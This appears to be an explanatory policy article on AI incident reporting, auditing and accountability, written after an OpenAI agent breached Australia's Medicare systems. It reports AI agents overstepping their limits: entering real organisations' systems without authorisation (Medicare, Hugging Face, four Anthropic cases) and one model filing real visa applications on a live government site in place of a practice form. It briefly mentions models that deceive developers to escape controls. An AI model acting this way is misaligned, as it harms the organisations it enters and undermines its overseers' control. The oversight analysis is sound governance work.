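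OpenAI has since made two slightly different promises. Kwon said on 6 October that it would notify those affected "even if we don't fully understand the situation". Nine days later Chris Lehane, now its chief global affairs officer, told reporters in Singapore that the company contacts an organisation "when we're confident that we've identified something". The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that he did not commit to a deadline. The statements are compatible if OpenAI needs to be confident only that an incident happened. But without a deadline, OpenAI decides how much confidence is enough, and outsiders can't tell when it has broken its promise.

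### What Australia's inquiries recommended

Australia's government carried out a rapid review and on 10 November accepted all 18 of its recommendations. It did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that cites the Guardian. One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The recommendations do not create a duty to report, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes. The government also said it would introduce mandatory safety standards and a new regulator, and plans to put a bill to parliament in 2027.

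The parliamentary committee that questioned Kwon made 46 recommendations in its final report. According to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, they include independent evaluation and auditing of the leading AI companies, and clear deadlines for reporting incidents. The recommendations are for future law and do not identify who at OpenAI decided to wait.

The committee also wants to protect companies that report, by barring regulators from using the information in certain compulsory reports to impose penalties. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found. This seems sensible, since a company that expects to be penalised based on its own report has a strong reason to decide that nothing reportable happened. The protection would be harder to justify if it also covered late reports. Head Topics reports that the government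 expects to protect companies that report in time.

### Which laws require a report, and how fast

Three jurisdictions outside Australia have set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. California's SB 53, which also protects some whistleblowers, is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, specifies the deadlines in days.

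| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | Due date if the clock had started on 12 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | 27 August |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 15 August |
| EU code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | 5 days after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August |

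California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to 15 days for some other harms.

OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia, longer than any of these deadlines allow, but the deadlines apply only to sufficiently serious incidents. SB 53 covers incidents in which someone dies or is injured because a developer loses control of a model or someone gets unauthorised access to its parameters. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases such a risk. California officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the research institute GovAI. The Medicare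 breach, which exposed aggregate statistics and file names, would probably not qualify either.

The EU's rules may cover more. OpenAI notified EU authorities about Hugging Face, but GovAI points out that the rules do not require an independent outside investigation after such a report. It is debatable whether the Medicare breach was "serious" in the EU's sense.

None of the three sets of rules would have required the developer to report to the Australian government. They require developers to inform a regulator in California, New York or Brussels, which may have no connection with the organisation that the agent broke into. A better law would require the developer to tell the affected organisation within a day or two that something had happened, and separately to send the regulator a fuller account once it knew more. Developers could report near misses to the regulator alone.

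Companies also have some control over when the disclosure period starts. According to a UN panel's account in Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues' *Who Can Say No?* (2026), OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If a law counts from when the company determines that an incident has occurred, slow analysis postpones the deadline. Counting from the first reasonable suspicion would remove most of this delay but cause more false alarms.

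A reporting deadline also doesn't help with incidents that nobody looks for. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had entered real organisations' systems.

The US government may soon have its own process for reporting AI incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August, when it was supposed to use a practice form. The White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way to report them. The practices that federal agencies have published for handling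 incidents are voluntary, and OpenAI wants Congress to make incident reporting mandatory. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered that request on 10 September, the day OpenAI's email reached Services Australia.

### Who audits the companies

A company chooses what to write in an incident report. An auditor can check the report by examining the company's records and practices against a set of criteria. The audit's value depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor can see, and what happens after a bad result.

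Illinois's SB 315 requires developers above a threshold to have an outside audit, so a company cannot cancel the audit in a year when it expects to do badly. But if the company chooses the auditor, an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. A state could reduce that pressure by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee charged to all developers.

California's approach includes a registry of AI auditors. A registry helps a state see who is doing this work and could let it remove those who do it badly. But registration does not give an auditor access to any company's systems, and a registered auditor can still depend on one large client for most of its income.

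The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker in law but covers more of the relevant companies. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and the companies will police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Each company will therefore presumably choose and pay its own auditor and decide how much to show them.

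If the auditor's findings go to the board committee, their effect will differ greatly between companies. At Anthropic, the trust appointed most of the directors, whereas at Meta and SpaceX the founder could replace any committee member who demanded changes. Publishing at least a summary of each audit would limit this problem, because investors and regulators could then act on the findings too.

In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs has proposed a more powerful overseer in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them, and that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access. It therefore wants a regulator that could demand independent verification of safety claims, pause risky training and block a release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House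 of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. These powers would give a bad finding consequences, but the proposal is so far only a recommendation to the British government, and the regulator would still need evaluators skilled enough to recognise a false claim.

### The offers from Amodei and Altman

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Altman promised the same at OpenAI. These "embedded evaluators" would see much more than annual auditors do, since they could read internal messages and watch decisions being made. Musk endorsed the idea, writing "Dario is right", but that did not commit xAI to it.

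An embedded evaluator might have made a difference in the Medicare case. Anyone with access to OpenAI's incident log could have seen the entry by 12 August and asked who was going to tell the Australians. The evaluator's contract would have determined whether they could tell the Australians directly. A strict confidentiality agreement could leave evaluators in the same position as OpenAI's former employees before 2024, who knew a good deal but couldn't disclose it.

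There is little public evidence of progress so far. Anthropic repeated its commitment in the filing for its public offering. The Australian committee also took up the idea in its final report and suggested that companies training models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a useful test for promises of this kind. A checkable answer needs a named person responsible for the decision, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop work that someone has used or tested. For embedded evaluators, each company could publish the evaluators' names, their start dates, how many of their access requests it refused, and whether they can publish criticism without its approval. The power to stop work is the hardest requirement to meet. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most laboratories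 outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but "cannot stop anything", and employee-level access would not change that by itself.

OpenAI proposed shared capability thresholds on 30 November 2026. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer takes extra precautions, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Shared thresholds would make it easier to compare companies, and harder for a company to set its threshold above whatever its next model can do. But two companies can agree on a threshold and still test for it differently. One might give its model the best tools and a week to attack a system, while the other gives its model an hour.

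To make such a promise checkable, the companies would need to agree on the test, who runs it, the score that crosses the threshold, what the developer must then do, and how many days it has to do it. They would also need a rule for changing the thresholds. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause when it became inconvenient, and a group of companies could loosen a shared threshold for the same reason, with each company facing less embarrassment than if it had acted alone.

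### Internal auditors who report to the board

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a check that any of these companies could introduce without a new law. An internal audit function is a permanent team that evaluates whether the company's ways of managing risk work. It is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually to the audit committee.

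Schuett uses a common model of corporate risk management with three "lines". The first line is the people who build and sell a product, who are responsible for its risks. The second is specialists who help and challenge them. The third is internal auditors, who stay out of daily operations so that they can tell the board whether the other two lines are doing their jobs.

An internal auditor at OpenAI could have taken ten old security incidents and traced each one from the first log entry to the day someone told the victim. If victims had often waited a month or never been told, the directors would have learned this before the Medicare breach. The auditor could also receive whistleblower complaints, and would give the board a source of information outside the chief executive's control. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero on internal audit.

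Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior management can capture it, and that its quality depends on the people who do it. Capture is the most serious danger when the chief executive's honesty is in doubt. If Altman could dismiss the head auditor or set their pay, the auditor would have much the same reasons for caution as any other employee, so the board should keep both powers. This gives limited protection if the founder elects the board. Studies of other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, but well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. Few auditors know how to judge a test of whether a model can hide its intentions.

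Internal auditors also report to directors, who may keep the findings to themselves, so a company with an excellent audit team could still tell a foreign government nothing.

### A public record of who decided what

Rosenbacke and colleagues mainly propose that a company write a record before it acts on a consequential decision. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. The company would later add what happened. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, while the public would get a summary naming the person who decided. The names of those who objected would stay with the supervisor, so that junior staff could object safely.

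For the Medicare breach, a public entry dated 12 August might have named one executive, stated that OpenAI would contact Australia after more investigation, and recorded whether anyone had urged the company to do so sooner. Parliament would then have known whom to call as a witness, and directors could have compared the entry with what the executive later told them. A dishonest executive could still write a misleading entry, but it would be a record from the time that others could later check against emails and logs.

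Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge three ways their proposal can fail. If nothing happens after a bad decision, "the name is decoration". If staff write down objections only afterwards, the record shows that someone listened, but not that the objections could have changed anything. And if reviews punish bad luck instead of bad judgment, managers will avoid hard decisions, like a surgeon who refuses the sickest patients to protect his death rate. They want reviewers to check whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings.

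They have not tested the system at an AI company. They examined fifty older mechanisms, including referees and the rule that halts trading on a stock exchange when prices move too fast, and found that almost all began as a single rule applied at a single point. This is a reason to start small, but it is little evidence of whether an AI company would keep honest records. Company lawyers would probably object to such records, because a dated warning that an executive overrode would help a plaintiff suing the company.

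The first step is voluntary, so a company could also choose which decisions to record. Releasing a model would obviously count, but waiting to send an email might not. Kwon's account suggests that staff were thinking about a technical problem and may never have treated the delay as a decision. A narrower rule would have worked better here. Whenever an agent enters another organisation's systems without permission, the company would have 24 hours to name the person responsible for telling that organisation.
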